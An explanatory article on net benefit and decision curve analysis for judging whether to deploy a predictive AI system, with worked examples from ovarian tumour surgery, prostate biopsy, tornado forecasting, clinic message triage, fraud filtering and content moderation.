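# Net benefit thresholds for deciding whether to deploy an AI system

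## Deployment decisions and the terms used to judge them

Net benefit is a measure that medical statisticians use to judge whether a predictive tool leads to better decisions than doing without it. It is the number of cases the tool correctly flags minus the number of false alarms, with false alarms weighted by how bad one is compared with how good a correct flag is. The tool is usually a model that estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a disease, and nearly all the evidence about how the measure behaves comes from such models. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an AI system in a particular setting faces the same question, but results from medicine may not hold in other fields.

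A tool can be right most of the time and still leave people worse off, so its accuracy (the share of its answers that are right) can be a poor guide to whether it helps. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and one occurred in 28 of those cases. He forecast none 2,703 times, and one occurred in 23 of those. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Few people would prefer a service that never warns of tornadoes, but these percentages give no reason to reject it because they don't measure how much a warning helps or how much harm a false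 alarm does.

### The terms, on one set of patients

The standard terms are easiest to learn from a single dataset. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women awaiting surgery. The surgeon chooses between an advanced operation, which suits a cancer, and a conservative one. The counts below come from flagging every woman whose estimated probability was 10% or more, a commonly recommended cut-off.

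| Term | Meaning | In the ovarian tumour data |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | A flagged case that has the condition | 414 flagged women had a malignant tumour |
| False positive | A flagged case that does not have it | 164 flagged women had a benign tumour |
| False negative | An unflagged case that has it | 20 unflagged women had a malignant tumour |
| True negative | An unflagged case that does not have it | 296 unflagged women had a benign tumour |
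| Prevalence | Share of all cases that truly have the condition | 434 of 894, or 49% |
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the tool flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of other cases that it leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, or 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that truly have the condition | 414 of 578, or 72% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Imperfect: 23% more malignant tumours than the probabilities implied |
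| AUC | Chance that a random true case gets a higher probability than a random other case | 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |

The area under the curve (AUC) measures what statisticians call discrimination. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off.

Sensitivity is the proportion of women with cancer who are flagged, and positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged women who have cancer. People often confuse the two, but when the surgeon has to decide, she knows who was flagged and not who has cancer. Both measures change with the cut-off, as does specificity, while AUC and calibration describe the probabilities before a cut-off is chosen. Prevalence depends on the setting. It was 49% among these women, who already had a tumour and a date for surgery. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*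 (Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI services on Moscow mammography data from 663,606 women, among whom prevalence was 2.9%.

### Acting on a case and putting a system into use

Suppose the ADNEX model gives a woman a 12% probability of malignancy. To choose an operation, her surgeon needs a threshold probability, at which acting and not acting are equally good. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Reasonable people choose different thresholds, and those discussed by Van Calster and colleagues' clinical contacts in several countries ranged from 5% to 40%. A patient's own preferences can also change the threshold.

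The hospital, by contrast, must decide whether its surgeons should consult the model at all. It has to compare how many patients, taken together, would fare with the model and without it. What would happen without the model is called the comparator. The simplest comparators need no tool and are known as act on all (give everyone the advanced operation) and act on none. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) separates this decision from the choice of a threshold. Patients and doctors choose thresholds, whereas the research answers a question about a population: "should doctors use this model, marker, or test in their practice?"

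Their hypothetical example shows how a marker with high sensitivity can still lead to worse decisions than current practice. A hundred men have raised levels of prostate specific antigen, a blood protein that can point to prostate cancer. Current practice is to biopsy all of them, which finds 25 aggressive cancers but means 75 unnecessary biopsies. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, 22 of whom have an aggressive cancer. If doctors biopsy only those 72, they avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies but miss three cancers. A urologist who would biopsy up to ten men to find one aggressive cancer counts finding it as worth nine unnecessary biopsies. By that standard, missing three cancers is as bad as doing 27 unnecessary biopsies, and the marker avoids only 25. For this urologist, biopsying all the men is therefore slightly better than using the marker, even though its sensitivity is 88%.

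Of the 28 men with a low marker, three have cancer, a risk of about 11%. That is still above the urologist's 10% threshold, so a urologist deciding case by case would biopsy them all anyway, and the marker would change nothing. The harm comes from adopting a rule of "no biopsy without a high marker". A urologist willing to do only five biopsies per cancer would judge the rule beneficial for the same hundred men, since three missed cancers would then weigh as much as 12 unnecessary biopsies.

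*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that hospitals need two kinds of evidence before adopting a clinical AI model. The first is validation in the setting where the model will run. Even if the model passes, hospitals also need a separate comparison of the benefits and the unnecessary reviews that result when its output triggers investigations.

Both decisions rest on expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasts, cites an estimate that gritting a road costs about an eighth of what an icy, untreated road would cost. If gritting costs 1, the loss is 8. On a night with a 20% chance of ice, leaving the road untreated has an expected cost of 1.6, so gritting is worthwhile. At a 10% chance, the expected cost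 is 0.8, so it isn't. Whether to subscribe to a forecasting service depends on the average over the whole winter. If ice forms on one night in ten, a council that never grits loses 0.8 a night on average and one that always grits spends 1. The service is therefore worth having only if it brings the average cost, including its own price, below 0.8. Richardson notes that such calculations assume that every consequence fits on one numerical scale and that the decision-maker cares only about the long-run average.

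### What accuracy, AUC and calibration leave open

In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes the "quality" of forecasts, which is how well they match observations, from their "value", which is the benefit to people who use them to make decisions. Accuracy, AUC and calibration all measure quality. In medicine, Van Calster and colleagues state that good discrimination and good calibration are not enough to conclude that doctors should use a model.

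Accuracy comes closest to a measure of value, but it is the wrong one for most purposes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy is a special case of net benefit in which a false positive and a false negative are equally bad. For the ovarian surgeon, that would mean a threshold of 50%, or one unnecessary advanced operation per cancer treated, which is outside the range any of the consulted clinicians would accept. Machine learning researchers still use accuracy widely. Flores and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences by the measures they reported. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two general conferences, where it appeared in more than half the papers, and AUC was the most common at the health conference.

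AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged at 0.91. No woman could then have a predicted risk above 1%, and a surgeon using a 10% threshold would give the conservative operation to all 434 women with cancer. The example is deliberately extreme, and multiplying by 100 would correct the error, but the AUC would not reveal it. A ranking measure is more suitable when a ward can act on only a fixed number of cases, as with intensive care beds, because the aim is then to put the right patients at the top of the list. Flores and colleagues treat AUC as a reasonable fit when nobody knows in advance how many places there will be.

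Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be useful in treatment decisions. A model that gave every woman in the ovarian study a probability of 49% would match the observed frequency perfectly but would not help a surgeon decide whom to treat differently. ADNEX understated the risk across almost its whole range, but it had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or on no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

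Deploying a model can change the outcomes it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The centre builds a model of six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withholds treatment from patients who would have benefited, they die sooner, and the model's predictions of poor survival come true. Its AUC after deployment is as good as before, or better. The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, and so was of no use for the decision.

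Those proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody. The problem also arises only when treatment can alter the outcome. An ovarian tumour is already malignant or benign when the surgeon picks the operation, so ADNEX's predictions cannot be self-fulfilling in this way. The warning applies fully to models that forecast survival, relapse or deterioration, and checking AUC every quarter would not detect the harm.

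The statistical measures are still useful. Lower AUC and poorer calibration both tend to reduce net benefit, so they help explain why a tool performs poorly and what might fix it. But as Vickers and colleagues note, nobody can say how high an AUC has to be to warrant clinical use, or how much miscalibration should rule a model out.

### Where the method came from

The first version of the formula was a response to Finley. In November 1884 the philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce published a short paper in *Science* that included an expression for the average profit per prediction. It adds a profit for each correct warning, subtracts a loss for each false alarm, and divides the total by the number of predictions. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first analytical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. It solved the problem that had made "never forecast a tornado"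 look like a winning strategy. Finley had 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms, so his forecasts do better than never forecasting a tornado if the profit from a correct warning is more than about 2.6 times the loss from a false alarm, which seems a modest requirement for tornadoes. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a radiotherapy paper, explains that net benefit is Peirce's figure divided by the profit on one true positive. In 1890 Nichols, another of Finley's readers, added the comparator, arguing that the value of official forecasts depends on what people would have done anyway from experience and the look of the sky.

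Peirce's expression scores a finished record of yes-or-no predictions, while the cost-loss model gives the probability above which a user should act. Richardson traces the model to the meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922. The user can pay a fixed cost for protection or risk a larger loss, and should pay whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost divided by the loss, as in the gritting example above. Under this model, the same forecast can be worth a good deal to some users and nothing to others. For a European forecast of rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02, Richardson found that users whose protection cost about 30% of the potential loss got up to 40% of the value that perfect forecasts would have given them. Users whose protection cost less than 20% or more than 60% of the loss got no value from the forecast.

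Besides treating or not treating, doctors can order a test, which carries its own risks and can be wrong. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. A test is worth doing only if its result can change the decision about treatment, and the prostate marker did not change that decision for the urologist with a 10% threshold.

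All of this was available by 1980, yet researchers went on judging prediction models by accuracy and related measures, partly for practical reasons. A full decision analysis often needed information beyond the data used to test the model, and was awkward to apply to a model whose output is a continuous probability. Vickers and Elkin removed both obstacles in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They used the threshold at which a patient would opt for treatment as a measure of how that patient weighs a false positive against a false negative. The same threshold therefore determines which cases are flagged and how much weight a false positive gets, and the test data supply everything else needed to calculate net benefit. Since people's thresholds differ, they plotted net benefit across a range of them, producing a decision curve. They tried the method on models that predict whether a prostate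 cancer has invaded the seminal vesicles, and could see at which thresholds each model was useful and which model was best. Van Calster and colleagues now count a measure of this kind among the essentials that any validation of a medical prediction model should report.

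## How net benefit is calculated

In *Decision curve analysis*, the threshold probability sets the weight of a false alarm. For example, a clinic might receive 1,000 messages from patients through its website, a few of them urgent. An AI system reads every message and flags some. A nurse opens flagged messages at once, and the rest wait in the ordinary queue.

### From indifference to an exchange rate

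Suppose the nurse knows only that a certain message has some probability of being urgent. She can open it now or leave it, and it can turn out to be urgent or not, which makes four outcomes. Write U(TP) for the value of opening an urgent message at once, U(FP) for opening a non-urgent one at once, U(FN) for leaving an urgent one in the queue and U(TN) for leaving a non-urgent one there. At the threshold probability t, opening and leaving have the same expected value:

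t × U(TP) + (1 − t) × U(FP) = t × U(FN) + (1 − t) × U(TN)

Millard, in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, rearranges this by collecting the urgent outcomes on one side and the non-urgent ones on the other:

t × [U(TP) − U(FN)] = (1 − t) × [U(TN) − U(FP)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting on a true case, or B: how much better things go when the nurse sees an urgent message now and not hours later. The bracket on the right is the harm of a false alarm, or H, which here means a few lost minutes and a delay for somebody else. So t × B = (1 − t) × H, and dividing gives the exchange rate:

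H / B = t / (1 − t)

The right-hand side is t expressed as odds. A threshold of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so a nurse who would open a message once its chance of being urgent reaches 10% is treating one prompt catch as worth nine unnecessary interruptions. At 5% it is worth 19 interruptions, and at 20% it is worth four. Solving for t gives the threshold in terms of the harm and the benefit, t = H / (H + B). *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same threshold from the rule of acting whenever the expected profit, p × B, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − p) × H.

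B and H are differences between outcomes, and only their ratio matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on any of the four outcomes. But the algebra does assume that the probability is right, and the net benefit formula adds a further assumption. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) explains that every true case must have the same expected benefit from action, and every other case the same expected harm, whatever risk the model predicts for it. Messages in a real inbox are unlikely to be so uniform. Reading a message about chest pain quickly does more good than quickly reading one about a prescription that runs out tomorrow, even if the clinic classes both as urgent. Yet a tool that catches the prescription message and misses the chest pain message would get the same net benefit as a tool that does the reverse.

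### The formula and its two baselines

Over n messages, the clinic gains B for every true positive and loses H for every false positive, so its average gain per message is (TP × B − FP × H) / n. That is Peirce's expression from 1884. Dividing by B, and replacing H / B with the odds of the threshold, gives net benefit:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Vickers and colleagues compare the calculation to working out the profit of an importer who buys wine in France for €1 million and sells it in the United States for $1.5 million. The importer has to convert both sums to one currency before subtracting. At $1.25 to the euro, the wine cost $1.25 million, so the profit is $250,000. Similarly, the net benefit formula multiplies false positives by t/(1 − t), which acts as the exchange rate, to convert them into units of true positives before subtracting them.

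Suppose that 5% of the clinic's messages are urgent, and that the AI system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The counts are then:

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit of the system is 0.040 − 0.095 × 1/9, or about 0.029. For every thousand messages, the system catches 40 urgent ones and raises 95 false alarms, which do as much harm as 10.6 catches do good. The clinic is as well off as it would be with a tool that caught about 29 urgent messages per thousand and raised no false alarms.

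On its own, 0.029 doesn't say whether to use the system. It needs the two defaults beside it. If the nurse opens nothing early, there are no true positives and no false positives, so acting on none has a net benefit of 0 at every threshold. If she opens everything at once, all the urgent messages become true positives and all the others false positives. Writing π for the prevalence:

NB of acting on all = π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t)

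For the clinic, responding immediately to every message would have a net benefit of 0.050 − 0.950 × 1/9, or −0.056. This is worse than leaving every message in the queue, which has a net benefit of 0. The AI system has a net benefit of 0.029, so it is better than either default.

Comparing accuracy would have led to the opposite conclusion, as it did with Finley's tornado forecasts. The system classifies 895 of every 1,000 messages correctly, while a clinic that treats no message as urgent classifies 950 correctly.

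The formula needs no separate term for the ten urgent messages that the system missed. The number of urgent messages is fixed at 50, so each miss reduces the number of catches by one. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, a teaching note (Kohn, 2009), counts misses directly by adding up the expected loss from each strategy. Suppose a missed urgent message is a loss of 1 and a false alarm is a loss of 1/9. Opening nothing early then has an expected loss of 0.050 per message, all of it from misses. Opening everything has an expected loss of 0.106, all of it from false alarms. Using the system has an expected loss of 0.010 from misses plus 0.0106 from false alarms, or 0.021 in total. That is 0.029 less than opening nothing, the same figure as before.

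Studies often report sensitivity and specificity and leave out the counts. The formula then becomes:

NB = sensitivity × π − (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit can never exceed the prevalence, because the best possible tool flags every true case and nothing else. The clinic's maximum is therefore 0.05. Kerr and colleagues suggest dividing net benefit by the prevalence to get a "standardized" version with a maximum of 1, which they find slightly easier to interpret. The message system's standardized net benefit is 0.59, equivalent to catching 59% of the urgent messages with no false alarms.

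Two tools can reach the same net benefit in different ways. At a 10% threshold, an increase of 0.01 could come from one more true positive per 100 messages, from nine fewer false positives, or from a mix of both. A tool that caught 31 urgent messages with 14 false alarms would therefore tie with the system that catches 40 with 95 false alarms. The tie holds only at 10%. A clinic that minded interruptions more would prefer the tool with fewer false alarms, and one that minded them less would prefer the other.

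### What the flagged and unflagged cases must contain

*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) expresses the comparisons with the defaults as percentages that most clinicians already know how to read. A tool has a higher net benefit than acting on no cases exactly when the share of flagged cases that have the condition is above the threshold t, and a higher net benefit than acting on all cases exactly when the share of unflagged cases that have the condition is below t.

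Net benefit is above zero when TP exceeds FP × t/(1 − t), or equivalently when TP/FP exceeds t/(1 − t). TP/FP is the odds that a flagged message is urgent, and t/(1 − t) is the odds at the threshold. Because higher odds mean a higher probability, net benefit is above zero when the positive predictive value exceeds t.

For acting on all, the useful observation is that a clinic that switches from opening everything to using the system changes only what happens to the unflagged messages. It gives up FN catches and saves itself TN interruptions. The change in net benefit is therefore:

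NB of the tool − NB of acting on all = [TN × t/(1 − t) − FN] / n

This is positive when FN/TN is less than t/(1 − t), which means the share of unflagged messages that are urgent is below t.

In the example, 40 of the 135 flagged messages (29.6%) and 10 of the 865 unflagged messages (1.2%) are urgent. The AI system is therefore the best of the three options for any threshold between 1.2% and 29.6%, so the nurses don't have to agree on 10%. If one nurse would open any message with at least a 3% chance of being urgent and another would require at least 25%, both should still prefer the system.

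The prostate marker failed the second of these conditions for the urologist with a 10% threshold. Finley's forecasts, by contrast, were worth having for anyone with a threshold between 0.9% and 28%, because tornadoes followed 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado and 28% of his warnings.

A system can have a high positive predictive value but a small net benefit if it flags few cases. Hoessly rewrites the formula as the share of cases flagged, divided by 1 − t, times the positive predictive value minus t. For the clinic this is 0.135/0.9 × (0.296 − 0.1), which again comes to 0.029. A system that flagged only five messages in 1,000, all of them urgent, would have a positive predictive value of 1 and a net benefit of 0.005.

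If a tool outputs probabilities, failing either condition can also be a sign that the probabilities are wrong around that threshold. A failure can also result from chance, because the rates are observed in a sample. The lower limit of 1.2% in the message example is calculated from ten missed messages, and another thousand messages might easily contain six or fourteen.

### Decision curves

An analyst needs a decision curve only when people disagree about the threshold. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) give the steps in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. The analyst picks a threshold, flags every case whose predicted probability reaches it, counts the true and false positives, calculates net benefit, and repeats this at the next threshold. The analyst does this for each tool under consideration, and also calculates net benefit at each threshold for acting on all cases. A tool that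 gives only a yes or a no can be included by treating yes as a probability of 1 and no as 0. Its flags are the same at every threshold, and only the weight on the false positives changes.

These are some points on the curves for the clinic. Acting on none is 0 throughout.

| Threshold t | Exchange rate | AI system | Act on all | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 | 0.039 | 0.040 | Act on all |
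| 2% | 1/49 | 0.038 | 0.031 | AI system |
| 5% | 1/19 | 0.035 | 0.000 | AI system |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.029 | −0.056 | AI system |
| 20% | 1/4 | 0.016 | −0.188 | AI system |
| 30% | 3/7 | −0.001 | −0.357 | Act on none |

The line for acting on all starts at the prevalence on the far left, where false alarms are given almost no weight, and falls more and more steeply as the threshold rises. It always crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence, here 5%. A tool can add the most near that crossing, because acting on all and acting on none both have a net benefit close to zero there.

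*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes decision curves as the primary method for assessing whether a prediction model is clinically useful, but many people still find them confusing. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) mentions a well-respected epidemiologist who claimed to have found no more than a couple of people in the world who could explain what the curves meant. The guide recommends reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference". The horizontal axis runs from people who worry most about missing a case, on the left, to people who worry most about acting needlessly, on the right. The best option for a person is the one whose line is highest at that person's position on the axis.

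The 2008 paper includes a curve based on real data from 740 men whose doctors recommended a prostate biopsy because of a raised blood marker. Of these men, 192 had cancer. Using a statistical model to decide whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everyone at thresholds from about 10%, and better than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. According to the paper, hardly any man would insist on a 50% risk before agreeing to a biopsy, and the plausible range is roughly 10% to 40%. The model was the best option across that range, so there was no need to settle whose threshold was right.

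A decision curve drawn from the same data used to build the model can overstate the model's net benefit. The 2008 paper gives the example of a model built on 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, a tenth of whom have the condition. Such a model will typically have an AUC of about 0.70 on those patients, although its true AUC is 0.50, and an uncorrected decision curve can also make it look useful. Analysts usually address this by testing the model on new cases or by using a statistical correction such as cross-validation, which repeatedly builds the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

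The most common misuse is to choose the threshold from the curve. Picking the highest net benefit in the AI system's column would give a threshold of 1%, which would mean the nurse should interrupt her work for almost anything. Kerr and colleagues explain that this makes no sense because the data behind a curve are predictions and outcomes, which don't measure how much good a prompt reading does or how much harm an interruption causes. Choosing the threshold at which the model is furthest above both defaults is also a mistake, and tends to set the threshold too high. The threshold has to come from the harms and benefits of the action. Otherwise, Hoessly warns, net benefit becomes arbitrary.

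For a similar reason, the figures in different rows of the table are not comparable. The system scores 0.035 at a 5% threshold and 0.016 at 20%, but it does not necessarily do twice as much good for the first clinic as for the second. Net benefit sets the value of a true positive at 1 for everybody, although a true positive may be worth far more to one clinic than to another. Millard and colleagues show that comparing or averaging net benefit across thresholds requires further assumptions about those values. They also compare decision curves with Brier curves, a method from computer science that measures losses and scales them differently. At any given threshold, both methods always rank the same model best, although the gaps between models look different when plotted.

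A net benefit curve for a whole population can also mislead if different points on it are read as results for different groups of people. Kerr and colleagues construct a population in which half the people have a threshold of 40% and half have a threshold of 60%, and two models whose population curves are almost identical. The first model has a net benefit of 0.202 at 40% and 0.140 at 60%, and these figures also hold within the corresponding halves. The second model has similar figures on the population curve, 0.196 and 0.134, but its net benefit is 0.143 within the 40% half and 0.191 within the 60% half. The first model is therefore better for the 40% half and the second for the 60% half, which the population curves don't show. Where groups have different thresholds, each needs its own curve.

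In strict decision theory, any gap between two lines matters, however small, and the 2019 guide argues that statistical significance is beside the point. For example, someone hurrying home should take a bus that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, even if the difference isn't significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty anyway, for instance with confidence bands. The bus argument is sound when the choice has to be made today and nothing is lost by switching, but it is weaker when a hospital would be replacing an established practice. The 2008 paper concedes that clinicians may then want to be sure that a model has only a low chance of making outcomes worse. A confidence interval can also help show whether to collect more data first.

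### Charging for the tool itself

The formula so far covers only what happens after a flag, but a tool can also impose a burden on every case it processes, flagged or not. This may be a licence fee and some staff time for software, or pain, radiation or an hour in a scanner for a medical test. It doesn't include the nurse's time on false alarms, because the exchange rate already accounts for that.

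Vickers and colleagues convert this burden into true positives by asking how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect. Their 2016 paper uses the example of a prostate model that needs a magnetic resonance scan. A doctor who would order at most 30 scans to find one aggressive cancer is treating the burden of each scan as equal to 1/30 of a true positive, or 0.033. The analyst subtracts that amount from the model's net benefit at every threshold, but subtracts nothing from the defaults because they don't use the scan.

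If the clinic's manager would process up to 100 messages to catch one urgent one, she subtracts 0.01 from the system's net benefit, which falls from 0.029 to 0.019 at the 10% threshold. The system is still the best option at thresholds from about 2.3% to 24%, compared with 1.2% to 29.6% before the subtraction. If she would process only 20 messages per catch, she subtracts 0.05, which makes the net benefit negative, and the clinic should leave its queue as it is.

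It is often easier to calculate the charge at which the tool would break even. Dividing 1 by the gain in net benefit gives a figure known in the clinical literature as the test trade-off. For the clinic, 1/0.0294 is about 34, so catching one urgent message must be worth at least the cost of processing 34 messages. If the system costs 20 cents a message, a catch must be worth at least about $7. Most clinics would presumably accept that readily, and the charge will seldom determine whether cheap software is worth deploying.

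This calculation measures the system's gain over the best alternative, which isn't always doing nothing. At a threshold of 2%, the clinic's best alternative is to open every message immediately, and the system increases net benefit by only 0.007 over that. For the system to be worthwhile, one catch would have to be worth processing about 134 messages.

*Reporting and Interpreting Decision Curve Analysis* (Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, 2018) compares two models for deciding whom to biopsy, built with data on 3,616 men, 313 of whom had high-grade prostate cancer. The simpler model used a blood test and a physical examination. The other added two measurements from an ultrasound probe inserted into the rectum, a much more intrusive addition than software. It raised net benefit by 0.0114, equivalent to finding 1.1 more high-grade cancers per 100 men. The ultrasound is therefore worth adding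 if a urologist would accept 88 of these examinations to find one more high-grade cancer. In terms of biopsies avoided, the same gain is equivalent to one fewer unnecessary biopsy for every 10 ultrasounds.

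## Setting the exchange rate between harm and benefit

The exchange rate has to come from people who know what the action does to those it reaches.

### Asking for a threshold

The usual question is how many unnecessary actions someone would accept to catch one case. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the example of 16 unnecessary operations for one ovarian cancer found, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 16), or 6%. Vickers and colleagues ask instead for the total number of biopsies a doctor would do to find one cancer, so an answer of ten means a threshold of 1/10, or 10%. The wording matters most when the answer is a small number. Someone who says "two" has a threshold of 33% if she means two unnecessary actions, and 50% if she means two actions in total.

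| Threshold t | Exchange rate | Needless actions accepted per caught case | Total actions per caught case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99, or 0.01 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 1/9, or 0.11 | 9 | 10 |
| 20% | 1/4, or 0.25 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most people find it easier to say which thresholds would be absurd than to choose the correct one. The urologist in Vickers and colleagues' paper would do a biopsy at about a 10% risk of cancer, but can imagine colleagues doing one at 6% or 7%. He rules out anything under 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer ought to be higher than that. Some older patients might wait until the risk reached 15%, but he can't imagine many refusing at more than 20%. The study therefore needs to cover thresholds from 5% to 20%, without identifying a single correct one.

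A threshold can also be calculated from the harm of each outcome. Wynants and colleagues score each outcome by the percentage of women who would die or become severely ill: 95 for a missed ovarian cancer, 15 for a treated one, 5 for a needless operation and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. The benefit of catching a cancer is then 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), again 6%. Doubling the harm of a needless operation would raise it to 11%. Wynants and colleagues concede that reliable figures of this kind are rare, and the figures may not apply in another country or decade.

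Researchers can also ask the people affected what trade-off they would accept. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European survey of 1,018 women, more than 60% of whom would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is about seven false alarms per cancer detected, or a threshold of 13%. Their true thresholds could be lower, since they might have accepted more false alarms. The size of the harm is also uncertain. Two European studies in the same review found that women were still worse off psychologically three years after a false alarm, while an American study found that the extra anxiety had gone within a year. People may also differ over what counts as a benefit. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* reports low-certainty evidence that over three quarters of patients aged 50 to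 69 value a fall in breast cancer deaths even if total deaths stay the same.

These questions make sense only once someone has specified what action a prediction will lead to. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tests a model that predicts which neurocritical care patients will die in hospital. The model's decision curve looked favourable, yet nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to discharge. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to closer monitoring, but it can kill a patient if it leads doctors to withdraw life support. The paper warns against using its cut-off to decide whether to withdraw life support and calls for studies that first define an action.

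### What accuracy assumes

At a threshold of 50% the exchange rate is 1, so net benefit is simply (TP − FP)/n. The true positives are all the true cases minus the missed ones, which means that net benefit at 50% is the prevalence minus the share of cases the tool gets wrong. Rearranged:

NB at 50% = accuracy − (1 − π)

The term 1 − π is the accuracy of acting on no cases. For the clinic that screens messages, the formula gives a net benefit of 0.895 − 0.950 = −0.055. Because 1 − π is the same for every option, the most accurate option also has the highest net benefit at a 50% threshold, wherever the cut-off for flagging lies. A team that flags messages at 10% but compares systems by accuracy is therefore using a different exchange rate to compare systems than it uses to flag messages.

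Wynants and colleagues found that, in their data, the ovarian tumour model made the fewest errors at a cut-off of 31% (with perfectly calibrated probabilities it would be 50%). Sensitivity was 88% and specificity 85% at this cut-off, compared with 98% and 61% at 6%. Among 1,000 such women, about 410 of whom have cancer, moving from 6% to 31% would avoid about 142 needless operations but miss 41 more cancers. That is between three and four operations avoided for each additional missed cancer, whereas the 6% threshold is based on treating one missed cancer as equal in harm to 16 needless operations. The cut-off that minimises errors can also change from one sample of patients to the next.

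The conference survey by Flores and colleagues suggests how common the assumption is. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at the machine learning conference ICML and 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At the health conference CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, a measure discussed below. A second, stronger language model rechecked these papers and the researchers checked a handful manually, but the percentages are still less precise than their decimals suggest. Many papers report several measures, and the survey doesn't show which one they relied on.

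### Fraud, content removal and model release

Outside medicine, published exchange rates are scarce and often vague. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*, a guide from a company that sells fraud filters, states that false positives are as costly as fraud. If one false positive costs as much as one fraud, the threshold for blocking a payment is a 50% probability of fraud. But the claim could be about total costs. In that case, if a shop wrongly blocks ten customers for every fraud it suffers, each blocked customer costs a tenth as much as a fraud, and the threshold is about 9%.

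For lending, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the scikit-learn software library, uses an estimate from earlier research that accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. Refusal is then right once the chance of default reaches 1/6, or about 17%. The tutorial's fraud example has no fixed ratio, because the loss depends on the size of the payment. If blocking a genuine customer always costs $5 in goodwill, a $20 payment should be blocked once the chance of fraud reaches 20%, and a $500 payment once it reaches about 1%, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of them. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* similarly assigns a gain or loss to each decision about a card payment and maximises the total.

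Companies can also change the exchange rate without stating it. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that its content filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", and accepted that they would catch less. In effect, he raised t, giving wrongful removals more weight relative to missed violations. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* summarises the company's later figures, which put correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Since net benefit is positive whenever the positive predictive value exceeds t, the removals were better than removing nothing for anyone with a threshold below 87%. But these averages include many obvious cases, so they don't show how confident Meta must be that a post breaks its rules before removing it, and they leave out the harmful posts that stay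 up.

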